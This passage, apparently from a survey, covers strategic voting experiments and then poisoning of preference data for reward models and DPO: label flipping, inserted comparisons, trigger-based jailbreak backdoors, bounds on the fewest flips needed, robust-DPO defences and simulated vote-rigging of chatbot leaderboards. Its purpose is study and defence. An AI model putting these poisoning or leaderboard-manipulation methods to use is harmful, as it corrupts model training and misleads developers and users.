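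The HodgeRank results are relevant to Bradley–Terry when comparisons are balanced, because both methods then give the Borda order and an attack that preserves the balance has the same effect on both. With unbalanced data, the attack would need a new test on the likelihood fit. None of these experiments fits Plackett–Luce to rankings of three or more alternatives. The bounds for ranking medians don't apply to Plackett–Luce either, because it doesn't minimise a distance to the ballots.

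### Recovering the honest strengths

Other researchers have asked whether an organiser can still recover the true ranking after an attack. According to Goibert and colleagues, Agarwal and co-workers (2020) studied this for Bradley–Terry, limiting how far the attacker can shift the results for pairs. Datar and co-workers (2022) allowed the attacker any strategy and measured robustness by a distance between distributions, which doesn't translate directly into a number of reversed pairs. Ma and colleagues add that the 2020 guarantees assume limits on which comparisons the attacker may change and by how much, and argue that such guarantees don't defend against an attacker who ignores those limits.

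A small example shows why recovery is possible. Suppose A, B, C and D have strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the comparisons fit Bradley–Terry exactly. The odds of A beating B are 2 to 1. An organiser can also work out these odds through C. A beats C at 4 to 1 and C beats B at 1 to 2, and multiplying the two gives 2 to 1, as does the same calculation through D. If an attacker rewrites the record between A and B so that B appears to win nine times out of ten, the direct odds become 1 to 9, but the median of the three estimates is still 2 to 1.

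The method fails once the attacker has corrupted most of the routes. An attacker who replaces a share of the votes on every pair corrupts every route. If the altered votes still fit some set of strengths, they can't be distinguished from honest votes by people with different opinions. Real preferences also deviate from the Bradley–Terry model, so the routes can disagree even without an attack.

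## How people behave when they can gain by misranking

Theorems and simulations can show that people could gain by misranking, but not whether they do it. Laboratory experiments can test this because the experimenter sets each person's preferences by choosing how much they earn from each result. Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot observe a voter's true ranking, so they look for behaviour that changes when the rule changes.

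### Borda in committees of three

Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested Borda on 144 people in Bonn, nearly all of them undergraduates. Committees of three ranked four alternatives, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last. The voters' true rankings were A, B, C, D for the first, B, A, C, D for the second and C, B, A, D for the third. Only the first voter knew what the others wanted. If the other two voted honestly, that voter's choice of ballot had these effects:

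| First voter's ballot | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (honest) | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 | B |
| A, D, C, B (burying B) | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 | A |
| B, A, C, D | 8 | 11 | 8 | 3 | B |

The first voter earned €4.20 if A won, €2.70 for B, €0.90 for C and nothing for D.

In half of the sessions, the first voter voted last and saw the other two ballots. When a profitable lie was available, these voters used one about half the time. In the other sessions, the first voter knew the others' preferences but not their ballots. Very few of these voters buried B, though most of them did misreport:

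| What the first voter did, knowing only preferences | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Put B first | 34 | 47% |
| Voted honestly | 17 | 24% |
| Cast a ballot that would make A win | 10 | 14% |
| Something else | 11 | 15% |

The largest group lied in favour of the alternative that would have won anyway. In a questionnaire, most said they wanted to avoid a bad result. Burying B leaves A only one point ahead, so a single unexpected ballot could make C win. Burying B would gain the first voter €1.50 if it worked and cost at least €1.80 if C or D won. Putting B first gives B a safe lead of three points.

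This caution was reasonable, because the other voters often misranked too. About a quarter of the ballots from people who knew only their own preferences were false. If each of the other two votes honestly three times in four, both do so only 56 percent of the time. To test whether the uninformed voters were trying to block a manipulator, Kube and Puppe ran another 96 people through a version in which everyone knew that nobody had extra information. About as many voters in the second and third roles misranked as before. Some of their comments suggested that they found it hard to just report their preferences because they had come to take part in an experiment.

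Kube and Puppe treat the rate of one half as an upper bound on manipulation in real elections, which are more complicated. That seems too strong, because their subjects had the informed role only once, learned no results until the end and stood to gain very little. People who vote repeatedly and see the results might learn to lie more often.

Even a misranking rate of one half can leave the winner unchanged in a larger electorate. In the earlier Perturbed Culture example with 1,000 voters, A led B by 400 Borda points, and the 300 voters who preferred B could together shift the margin by 600 points by burying A. If a random half of them did so, A would still lead by about 100. If only 14 percent did, A would lead by more than 300, and any who put A first for safety would widen the gap.

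*Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared Borda with plurality and approval voting, in which people vote for as many alternatives as they like. Plurality produced the most honest votes and the most best responses to other people's votes. Borda produced the fewest of both, which fits the Bonn results. People often misrank under Borda, but not necessarily in the way that would help them most.

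### Exaggeration under averaging

Under averaging, a voter needs to know only whether the mean will be above or below their own opinion to gain by exaggerating, and people quickly learn to do this.

De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, assigned each of 168 students in Milan a position on a line from 0 to 20. In groups of 21, each student chose a number and earned more the closer the group's average was to their position. The instructions never mentioned voting. In groups that knew each number was assigned to exactly one member, students chose the end of the line nearer their position 44 percent of the time and their true position 9 percent of the time. These figures exclude students at 0, 10 and 20, for whom honest and strategic choices can coincide. Groups without this information behaved much the same.

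Students near the ends of the line exaggerated most often, 58 percent of the time compared with 23 percent for those near the middle, even though they had the least to gain. A student at 1 who reports 0 lowers the average by only 0.05, while a student at 9 who reports 0 lowers it by 0.43. But the student at 1 can be almost certain that the average will be too high. The student at 9 can't be as sure, and exaggerating in the wrong direction makes the result worse. As in Bonn, uncertainty seems to have discouraged lying more than small gains did.

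Theories differed on how much people would exaggerate when their votes were averaged, so Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, ran an experiment in which people chose the quantity of a public good this way. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, describe their own findings as in line with that study. They had 120 people in Karlsruhe, in groups of five, divide 100 units of money among three projects. Half of the groups used the mean. Each person had an ideal division and earned up to €2 a round, depending on how close the result came to it.

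Under the mean, only 6 percent of votes were honest. When people knew nothing about the others' preferences, the honest share fell from 21 percent in the first round to 2 percent in the fifth. About 36 percent of all votes exactly matched the equilibrium that Puppe and Rollmann expected people to find, in which nearly everyone gives all the money to one project. That share was only 11 percent in one of the four sets of preferences, where the equilibrium required two of the five people to give everything to a project that wasn't their favourite.

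The other groups used the median for each project, scaled so that the three amounts added up to 100. This rule isn't strategyproof, as one set of ideal divisions shows:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Person 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| Person 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Person 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |

The medians are 10, 10 and 60, which become 12.5, 12.5 and 75 when scaled up to total 100. If person 1 reports 35, 35 and 30 instead, the medians become 10, 10 and 30, and doubling them gives exactly 20, 20 and 60. Nobody in that position found this lie, even when they could see everyone's ideal division.

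Under the median rule, most people could not gain by misreporting, yet only 19 percent of votes were honest. Many of the false votes did no harm because they did not change the median. About 60 percent of all votes, honest or not, would have been the best reply if everyone else had voted honestly. Average earnings were about 18 percent higher than under the mean.

### Dropping the highest and lowest scores

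Some panels try to discourage exaggeration by discarding the highest and lowest scores before taking the mean. *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) shows that people still have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five people want results of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. In equilibrium under the plain mean, the first three report 0 and the other two report 10, which gives 4. Dropping one score from each end of the same reports gives about 3.3. If the person who wants 3 then honestly reported 3, the result would rise to about 4.3, which is further from 3.

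In the laboratory groups of five, people exaggerated about as much with this trimming as without it. They became more honest only under the median, which discards every report except the middle one.

Ski judges reacted differently. Until the 2018/19 season, five judges scored each freeski halfpipe run out of 100, and the result was the mean of their scores. The sport then moved to six judges, occasionally seven, and began dropping the highest and lowest scores. In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) used 29,383 scores from before and after the change to test whether judges favoured athletes from their own country.

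| Extra points for a compatriot, compared with the other judges | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All scores count | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Highest and lowest dropped | −0.10 | 0.21 |

After allowing for differences between runs and between judges, Krumer and colleagues found significant favouritism before the change and generally none after it. The original bias was small, because an extra half point from one of five judges raises the mean by a tenth of a point, while two judges' scores for the same run typically differed by 2.4 points.

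A judge might honestly overrate a compatriot, but that error shouldn't depend on how the organisers combine the scores. The drop therefore suggests that the judges controlled at least some of their favouritism.

Reputation may explain the decline better than smaller gains from lying, which don't fully account for it. The official results show every judge's score and mark the dropped ones as deleted, while people in the laboratory had no professional reputation to protect. Dropping the top score limits what a judge can achieve with a very high one, but each remaining score now counts for a quarter of the result on a six-judge panel, up from a fifth. A judge who adds half a point and stays within the range of the others can therefore have more influence than before.

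Other changes make the cause less certain. After the 2019/20 season, the organisers introduced an automatic alert for scores far from the rest, which could also have restrained biased judges. But Krumer and colleagues note that the spread of scores for a run didn't shrink afterwards.

### A vote about real projects

Student voters in Karlsruhe exaggerated much less when the choice was real and no personal payment depended on it. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) invited 510 students by email to divide donations between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden, and 140 voted. Each group of 17 controlled €100. Half of the groups used the mean and half the median.

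Of the 74 people who voted under the mean, only five said afterwards that they had voted untruthfully. One wanted €85 for the workshop, expected it to get €51 and voted for €100. Two of the five cast the best vote given what they expected from the others, and two more came close. Under the median, where exaggerating rarely helps, six of 66 said they had voted untruthfully.

People may not admit to lying, but their votes support their answers. If the mean had encouraged exaggeration, votes under the mean should have been more spread out than votes under the median. Puppe and Rollmann found no significant difference in spread, though a sample this small could miss a moderate one.

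The students had some power to change the result, since an average of about five people voted in each group under the mean and a typical vote moved the division by €4.48. But they voted once, knew little about the others' opinions and had no earlier results to learn from. In the laboratory, only 21 percent of votes under the mean were honest even in the first round without information, so practice can't explain the whole difference. Money may have made the laboratory task feel like a game to win, while the campus vote felt like a request for an opinion.

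Strategic voting is also fairly uncommon in national elections, which mostly use other rules. Meffert and Gschwend (2011), in *Polls, coalition signals and strategic voting*, put it at typically 5 to 15 percent of the electorate. Many voters already prefer one of the leading candidates or parties and cannot gain by lying, so this figure doesn't show that most people who could gain vote honestly.

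### From voters to annotators

None of these experiments involved people labelling answers for a language model. Paid annotators usually have less to gain than the laboratory subjects, because they earn the same whichever answer wins. They also know little about other people's votes, like the uninformed Bonn voters, most of whom ranked honestly.

Quality checks could give annotators a different reason to misreport. If an employer compares their choices with those of other annotators, the safest choice is the one they expect the others to make. Annotators who choose this way would be acting like the Bonn voters who put B first, and would make the majority look larger than it is. A minority opinion could then disappear from the data even if no one was trying to influence the model.

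Users who want a chatbot to behave in a certain way have more at stake, and companies with a model on a leaderboard have even more. Fleisig and colleagues point out that rankings affect publicity, funding and revenue. Leaderboard voters can also see the published ranking change, a kind of feedback that encouraged exaggeration in Milan. But Fleisig and colleagues simulated the false votes in their study, so their results show how much damage such votes could do, not how many people cast them.

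False reports in annotation data don't prove that someone is steering the model. A careless annotator may choose almost at random, which mainly pulls the win rates towards an even split. An annotator who has a chatbot make the comparisons may favour the same kinds of answer every time, which could look like steering even though the annotator doesn't care what the trained model does.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same comparisons to two randomly chosen groups of annotators, pay both the same basic wage and offer one a bonus if the trained model behaves in a specified way. Carelessness and reliance on a chatbot should affect both groups about equally, unless the bonus also makes people work harder. If the bonus group's votes shift towards the rewarded behaviour, that would be evidence of steering.

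## Poisoning experiments on reward models and language models

Researchers can study poisoned training data without finding dishonest annotators. They falsify part of a public dataset of human comparisons, then compare a model trained on the altered data with one trained on the original.

The attacker usually changes the data in one of two ways. In *label flipping*, the attacker reverses which answer counts as preferred but leaves the prompts and answers unchanged, which any annotator could do. In *insertion*, the attacker adds new comparisons, often with answers written for the purpose, as someone could by contributing to a public dataset. *DPOison-VL* (2026) demonstrates a third method, which is to make invisible changes to images in the training data of a model that handles pictures and text. Every label remains valid, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

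Attackers also have different aims. One may want to make the model generally worse at telling good answers from bad. Another may want it to favour something specific, such as longer answers or praise for a brand. A third may want a *backdoor*, which leaves the model's behaviour normal until a prompt contains a certain word or phrase, called the *trigger*.

Random flips do little overall damage relative to their number. In the recipe example from the section on annotators, 60 percent of votes favoured a safety warning. If an attacker reverses 30 percent of all votes at random, support for the warning falls only to 54 percent, and the reward model still scores recipes with the warning higher, though by a smaller margin. If the attacker reverses the same number of votes but targets only those for the warning, support falls to 30 percent.

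### From a changed label to a changed answer

In ordinary RLHF, a false label first shifts the reward model's scores, even on prompts the attacker never touched. A second round of training then passes this shift on to the language model. But the language model generates the answers scored in that round, so if it never generates the kind of answer the attacker wants, that round can't reinforce it.

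*Best-of-N* is a simple form of this second round. The language model writes $N$ answers to each prompt and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose 1 percent of answers mention a brand, and a poisoned reward model always scores those highest. With $N=32$, about 28 percent of prompts get at least one answer that mentions the brand, so the brand appears in about 28 percent of the new training answers. This amplification requires some answers to mention the brand already; if none ever do, the share stays at zero.

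DPO instead minimises

$$-\sum\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\tau$ is the inverse of the $\beta$ in the first section's training formula. A flipped label swaps $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$, so it acts on the language model directly. But the loss depends only on how the two answers compare with each other. An answer can become a thousand times more likely, overtake its rival and still be too rare for users to see.

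*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) suggests this as one reason its attack changed models' learned preferences much more than their answers. After DPO training with 10 percent poisoned pairs, a Pythia model and a Qwen model both preferred the attacker's answer in about 99 percent of the poisoned training pairs. On new prompts, the attack succeeded only 30 percent of the time for Pythia and 7 percent for Qwen. An experiment that measures only learned preferences can greatly overstate the change in a model's answers.

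### Early results

Later experiments followed the pattern of four from 2023 and 2024. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) flipped labels to make answers longer, which costs users more when companies charge by length. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) planted a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) inserted comparisons that favoured praise or criticism of a chosen company or group. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) studied backdoors under DPO.

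| Experiment | Models | Share poisoned | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 5% | Mean answer length rose from 63 to 86 tokens |
| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | 0.5% | Reward model's accuracy with the trigger fell from 75% to 44% |
| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | About 5% | The backdoor survived in the language model |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 | 1% and 4.6% | Reward models favoured the planted answers over people's preferred ones 90% and 88% of the time |
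| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama, Mistral and Gemma, 7B each | 0.5% | DPO produced harmful behaviour |

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, flipping selected labels lengthened answers more than flipping random ones. Random flips, all from pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, raised the mean length only to 74 tokens. The selected flips also did less damage to safety, raising the share of harmful answers from 7.4 to 9.9 percent, compared with 13.7 percent for random flips.

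Rando and Tramèr needed about ten times as much poisoned data to affect the final language model as to mislead the reward model. Their attacker could do more than flip labels, because annotators in this setting write their own prompts and can put the trigger in them. Even poisoning 10 percent of the data did not noticeably reduce the reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons, so a standard test would not have exposed the attack.

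The 90 percent figure from Baumgärtner and colleagues comes from a Reddit dataset on which the reward model already favoured the planted answers 65 percent of the time before poisoning, perhaps because a language model had written them. The rise from 22 to 88 percent on the other dataset is stronger evidence. The planted answers made up 1 percent of the Reddit comparisons but 5.1 percent of the examples used to train the language model before the reward model was used. This made the language model more likely to write such answers, a tendency that later training could then amplify. Using separate data for the two models weakened the attack, but attempts to detect the planted comparisons did not work well.

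Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast the 0.5 percent of poisoned data that sufficed for DPO with the minimum of 4 percent for methods based on PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Rando and Tramèr used. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports weaker results for DPO even with 10 percent poisoned data, which suggests that 0.5 percent is not a general threshold. Experiments differ in their triggers, models and definitions of success, so *PoisonBench* (2024) offers a common benchmark for testing how vulnerable language models are to poisoned preference data.

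None of the models in the table has more than 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between models with 7 and 13 billion, but that range is too narrow to tell what share of poisoned data would affect the much larger models of 2026.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified features in a reward model's internal activity that track whether an answer is safe, and used them to score how strongly each comparison contributes to safety training. In reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, flipping a small set of high-scoring comparisons substantially lowered safety but barely affected general chat performance. The same scores help defenders, since removing the lowest-scoring comparisons made the reward model safer.

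Some developers can avoid preference labels by training with automatically checkable rewards, such as whether a sum is correct. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this leaves a preference poisoner no labels to falsify. The method doesn't work for questions of taste or judgement, which are the usual reason for collecting preferences.

### How much an attacker must insert

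Experiments usually fix the poisoned share in advance and measure the effect, whereas a breakdown function gives the smallest share that produces a chosen effect. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach for insertion. Its attacker knows everything about the training, can write answers with any features, and wants the trained model to end up close to a chosen target.

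In the earlier 60–40 example, forcing a tie took 20 added or 10 flipped votes per 100 honest votes, so the number needed grows in proportion to the dataset.

Let $\bar n$ be the number of honest comparisons, $\theta^{\dagger}$ the reward weights the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty that keeps weights small. In the setting of prompts and single answers, Nika and colleagues prove that an attacker who wants those weights can succeed with at most about

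$$\frac{\lambda\|\theta^{\dagger}\|^{2}+2\bar n\,\|\theta^{\dagger}\|}{0.28}$$

inserted comparisons. The constant 0.28 comes from a limit on how much one comparison can help. A comparison between two similar answers teaches the model little, and so does one whose result the target weights already predict with near certainty.

If there are no honest data, $\lambda=1$ and the target weights have length 3, then 33 poisoned comparisons are enough. With 100,000 honest comparisons, the formula gives more than two million. Experiments have succeeded with a few percent of the data, so the formula is a very loose upper bound on the number an attacker needs.

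For DPO there is also a lower bound. Ignoring the allowed error, it is

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\,\|\theta^{\dagger}-\theta_{\text{base}}\|^{2}-\bar n,$$

where $\theta^{\dagger}$ and $\theta_{\text{base}}$ are now the language model's target and starting weights. If these are 10 units apart and $\lambda=1$, the first term is about 360, so the bound is negative, and therefore empty, once there are more than 360 honest comparisons. The theorems thus don't establish that an attacker needs more insertions as the dataset grows, although Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) describe them that way in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*.

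Nika and colleagues also compare the two training methods and conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the starting model. This need not contradict Pathmanathan and colleagues, who found DPO easier to poison. The comparison relies on the same lower bound, so it is informative only for distant targets or small honest datasets, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues planted narrow backdoors in a large amount of honest data.

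### The fewest flips for a chosen reward model

An attacker who can only flip labels has to work with the existing answers. In November 2025, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues studied the minimum number of flips needed to produce a chosen reward model in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*.

Different sets of flips can have the same effect. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. Reversing the first two results gives every alternative one win, and so does reversing only the third. The Bradley–Terry fit depends only on win totals here, so an attacker can produce the same fit with one flip as with two.

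The same happens in a linear reward model, with features in place of alternatives. Let $\alpha_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, and $\mu_i$ the share of votes for the first answer. The votes enter the likelihood equation only through the sum $\sum_i\mu_i\alpha_i$, so any two sets of votes with the same sum produce the same reward model. An attacker therefore needs to make only the smallest change to the votes that reaches the required sum. If the attacker could change labels by fractions, a computer could find this change efficiently.

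With $N$ comparisons and $d$ features, the sum has only $d$ components, so a large dataset usually offers many ways to match it. In simulations, the attacker began to save effort once there were roughly five times as many comparisons as features. If the features stay fixed during training, adding more can't reduce the effort needed, because each one gives the attacker another component to match.

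Kusaka and colleagues tested the idea on language models trained with DPO. They began with the attack from *RLHFPoison*, which flips 5 percent of labels to lengthen answers, and reduced the number of flips. The table shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on honest data.

| Dataset and model | Flips saved | Added length, all flips | Added length, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
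| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 30% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20% | 163% | 127% |

HH-RLHF has 160,800 comparisons, about twice as many as PKU-SafeRLHF, and the method saves more flips there, as the theory predicts, but the attack also weakens. For Phi-3.5-mini, using 30 percent fewer flips halved the added length, so each remaining flip had less effect. On a third dataset, with fewer training comparisons than features, the method did not reduce the number of flips.

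The theory assumes fixed features, fractional label changes and a perfectly fitted reward model, but DPO here trained the entire language model, which changed its features. Kusaka and colleagues show that when features can change, an attacker might need far fewer flips in the worst case, but they consider this too pessimistic. The worst case requires the model to learn exactly the features that suit the attacker, and training may well produce others.

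### One flip, one fixed shift

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues found a similar structure in *log-linear* DPO, where the probability of an answer is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$ for fixed features $\phi$. Let $\alpha$ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other one, and let $p$ be the probability that DPO's current fit gives to the recorded label. That label pulls the weights along $\alpha$ with force $\tau(1-p)$. If an attacker flips it, the new label pulls them the opposite way with force $\tau p$. The difference is

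$$\tau(1-p)\,\alpha-(-\tau p\,\alpha)=\tau\alpha.$$

The probability $p$ cancels, so the flip shifts the total negative gradient by the same vector at every stage of training.

This makes the cost of an attack easier to analyse. At the attacker's target weights, the honest data and the penalty exert some total pull $g$. Training settles at the target only if the flips cancel that pull:

$$\tau\sum_{i\ \text{flipped}}\alpha_i=g.$$

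If each answer's features have length at most 1, no $\alpha_i$ is longer than 2, and the attacker needs at least $\|g\|/(2\tau)$ flips. Copying every comparison once doubles the honest pull, so if the penalty is small, this bound roughly doubles and the share again stays about the same. With the same limit on feature length, an inserted comparison also has a pull of at most $2\tau$, so the lower bound holds for insertion too. Yang and colleagues note that a smaller $\tau$ weakens each flip, but it also weakens the pull of each honest label, so lowering $\tau$ isn't a reliable defence.

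Finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard in general, and for some targets no set works. Yang and colleagues prove that $K$ flips can't reach the target if

$$\|g\|^{2}>b^{2}\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big),$$

where $b$ is the length of the largest shift from one flip and $\mu$ measures how nearly parallel the two most similar shifts are, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. With $b=1$, 100 flips can cancel a pull of at most 10 if $\mu=0$, 33 if $\mu=0.1$ and 100 if $\mu=1$. Varied comparisons therefore make an attack harder. But $\mu$ depends on the most similar pair in the whole dataset, so a single near-duplicate can make this guarantee almost useless.

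The tests were small. In one, Yang and colleagues planted an attack of 7 flips among 50 real comparisons, and their methods recovered all 7. The retrained model was about 19 times as far from the honest model as from the target. This confirms the mathematics for cases built to have a solution, but it doesn't show what share of comparisons an attacker would need to flip against a full language model. A full model's features change during training, so the shift caused by each flip changes too.

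### A version of DPO that resists flips

The length of the shift caused by flipping a label depends on the two answers but not on which one the label prefers. Organisers can therefore calculate every comparison's potential influence before training, and an attacker can't disguise it by flipping labels. Yang, Xu and Lai used this to build two defences in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026). Both select the $K$ comparisons with the most potential influence, without trying to identify the false labels, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the organisers expect. Trim-K removes these comparisons, while Soft-Trim-K gives them less weight.

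Let $s_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th largest potential influence among $N$ comparisons. For any attack of up to $K$ flips, Trim-K keeps the average pull on the weights within

$$E+\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

of what the full honest dataset would produce. The second term covers flips among the remaining comparisons, and $E$ is the error from discarding honest ones. The theorem then limits how far the final weights can drift, provided that training stays within a bounded region and the data constrain every direction in which the weights move. The guarantee fails if there are more than $K$ flips.

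The organisers can't calculate $E$ without the honest labels, so Yang and colleagues also give an upper limit for it, $\big(K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}\big)/N$. In ordinary DPO without any defence, $K$ flips can shift the average pull by at most $\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}/N$, which is never larger than that limit. The guarantee that organisers can calculate is therefore never tighter than the limit for ordinary DPO. Only experiments can show whether trimming helps, because that depends on how much honest information the removed comparisons contain.

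The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, fixed features from a small text model, and attacks that flipped 30 percent of the labels. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a model trained with ordinary DPO on honest labels. The divergence is 0 when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. The penalty discourages moving the weights away from their starting values.

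| Method | No attack | Random flips | Most influential flipped | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
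| DPO designed for shifts in the data (WDPO) | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped the most influential comparisons, but those are the ones it removes. Against the targeted attack, which aimed for specific weights, it removed only 42 percent of the flipped comparisons along with many honest ones, and the result was worse than with no defence. Adding the penalty helped, but most of the improvement came from the penalty, which on its own reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming reduced it further to 0.118. WDPO, an older method, did better than either.

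The zeros in the column without an attack apply only if the organisers know there is no attack and set $K=0$. If they prepare for 30 percent flips when every label is honest, Trim-K ends up 0.018 from ordinary DPO and Soft-Trim-K 0.007. The penalty moves the model further, by 0.069, even when $K=0$. These figures measure distance from the model that honest labels would produce, and a greater distance does not necessarily mean worse answers.

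That drawback matters most when attacks are small. In further tests on three datasets with 5 percent of labels flipped, the penalised versions were two to three times as far from the honest model as ordinary DPO, and Trim-K without the penalty was no better than ordinary DPO. The penalised versions did clearly better only when the attacker flipped 20 or 30 percent. Most of the early experiments poisoned 5 percent or less, and at that level these defences could do more harm than the attack.

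### What a fair comparison of rules would need

None of these experiments compares Bradley–Terry with Borda, Kemeny or averaging. Nearly all of them train a reward model or a DPO policy with a Bradley–Terry loss, so they measure how that loss responds to false labels. The robust DPO tests come closest to a comparison because they apply several losses to the same flipped labels, although all of these losses are variations on Bradley–Terry. The correction for random noise gave the best result against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack, which suggests that the choice of rule could matter a great deal.

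The usual data can't show a difference between most of the rules. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, a single annotator judged each pair of answers. With one vote on two answers, Borda, Kemeny and Plackett–Luce all rank the preferred answer first. To compare the rules, several people would need to rank the same three or more answers to each prompt, and also rate them so that averaging could be included.

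Researchers could then combine the reports on each prompt under each rule and train otherwise identical reward models on the results. Kemeny produces only an order, while Plackett–Luce and averaging also produce scores, so the reward models should be trained only on the orders. Otherwise a rule with larger gaps between its scores might move the language model further even on honest data. The starting model, the amount of training and the permitted distance from the starting model should also be the same for every rule. The median-based method of Kleine Buening and colleagues would need a separate test, because it combines reward models instead of rankings.

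The attacker's budget should be measured in reports or annotators, because the same number of false reports can produce very different numbers of false labels. Suppose five people judge each pair, all honest people agree, and the majority decides the label. If 5 percent of reports are false and spread at random, only about 0.1 percent of the labels are wrong. But if the attacker can place three false reports on each chosen pair, the same 5 percent makes 8.3 percent of the labels wrong. If Bradley–Terry were fitted to the individual reports, 5 percent of the reports it uses would be false in both cases. Majority labels would therefore look much safer than individual reports if a study tested only random errors, and less safe if it tested only concentrated attacks.

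Experiments should also test each rule against the attack that hurts it most. In the earlier calculations with fake ballots, reversed rankings were more effective against Kemeny, while ballots aimed at one pair were more effective against Borda. The results should include both how far the attack moves each rule's outcome from its honest outcome and how people outside the experiment judge the quality of the answers, since an attack could not change the outcome of a rule that ignored every report, but that rule would be useless.

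Finally, each rule would need several training runs. In Kusaka and colleagues' results for Llama-2-13b on PKU-SafeRLHF, the full attack increased length by 25 percent, while an attack with 8 percent fewer flips increased it by 37 percent. If training alone can cause variation of that size, a single run per rule could easily put the rules in the wrong order.

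## Vote manipulation tested on chatbot leaderboards

Testing the effect of false votes takes much less computation on a chatbot leaderboard than on a language model in training. Researchers take a stored copy of real votes, add or remove some, and fit the scores again. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* reports that checking whether a few votes decide the top places in a dataset of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

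### How a vote moves a model that isn't in it

Arena scores its models with a Bradley–Terry fit. In the method that paper describes, a win counts twice and a tie counts as one win for each side. The leading models have similar scores. Hays and colleagues noted that in March 2026 the first-place model beat the twentieth-place model only 58 percent of the time.

Suppose voters have compared each pair of models A, B and C 100 times. B beats A 52 to 48, and both beat C 70 to 30, so B ranks first. The table shows how many extra votes of each kind would put A first.

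| Extra votes | Number needed |
|---|---|
| A over B | 5 |
| C over B | 6 |
| A over C | 15 |

The votes for C over B don't involve A, but they work for the same reason burying did in the seven-voter example. B has only one score, and a loss to C lowers it. Votes for A over C have less effect because the fitted scores already predict that A will win.

Under Kemeny, the six votes for C over B would change nothing, since B would still beat A by 52 to 48. None of the leaderboard experiments tests Kemeny, though, and the lack of data would be a problem for it, because 100,000 votes across 55 models give only about 67 votes per pair.

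Strategic voting on a leaderboard depends on recognising the anonymous models, which researchers have found is often possible.

### Votes needed and places gained

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on 1.67 million stored votes from Chatbot Arena. Their attacker recognised the target model 95 percent of the time, voted for it whenever it seemed to appear, and otherwise did not vote. Near the top of the ranking, moving a model up one place took between 322 and 1,236 votes.

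| Move | Votes cast | Comparisons viewed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

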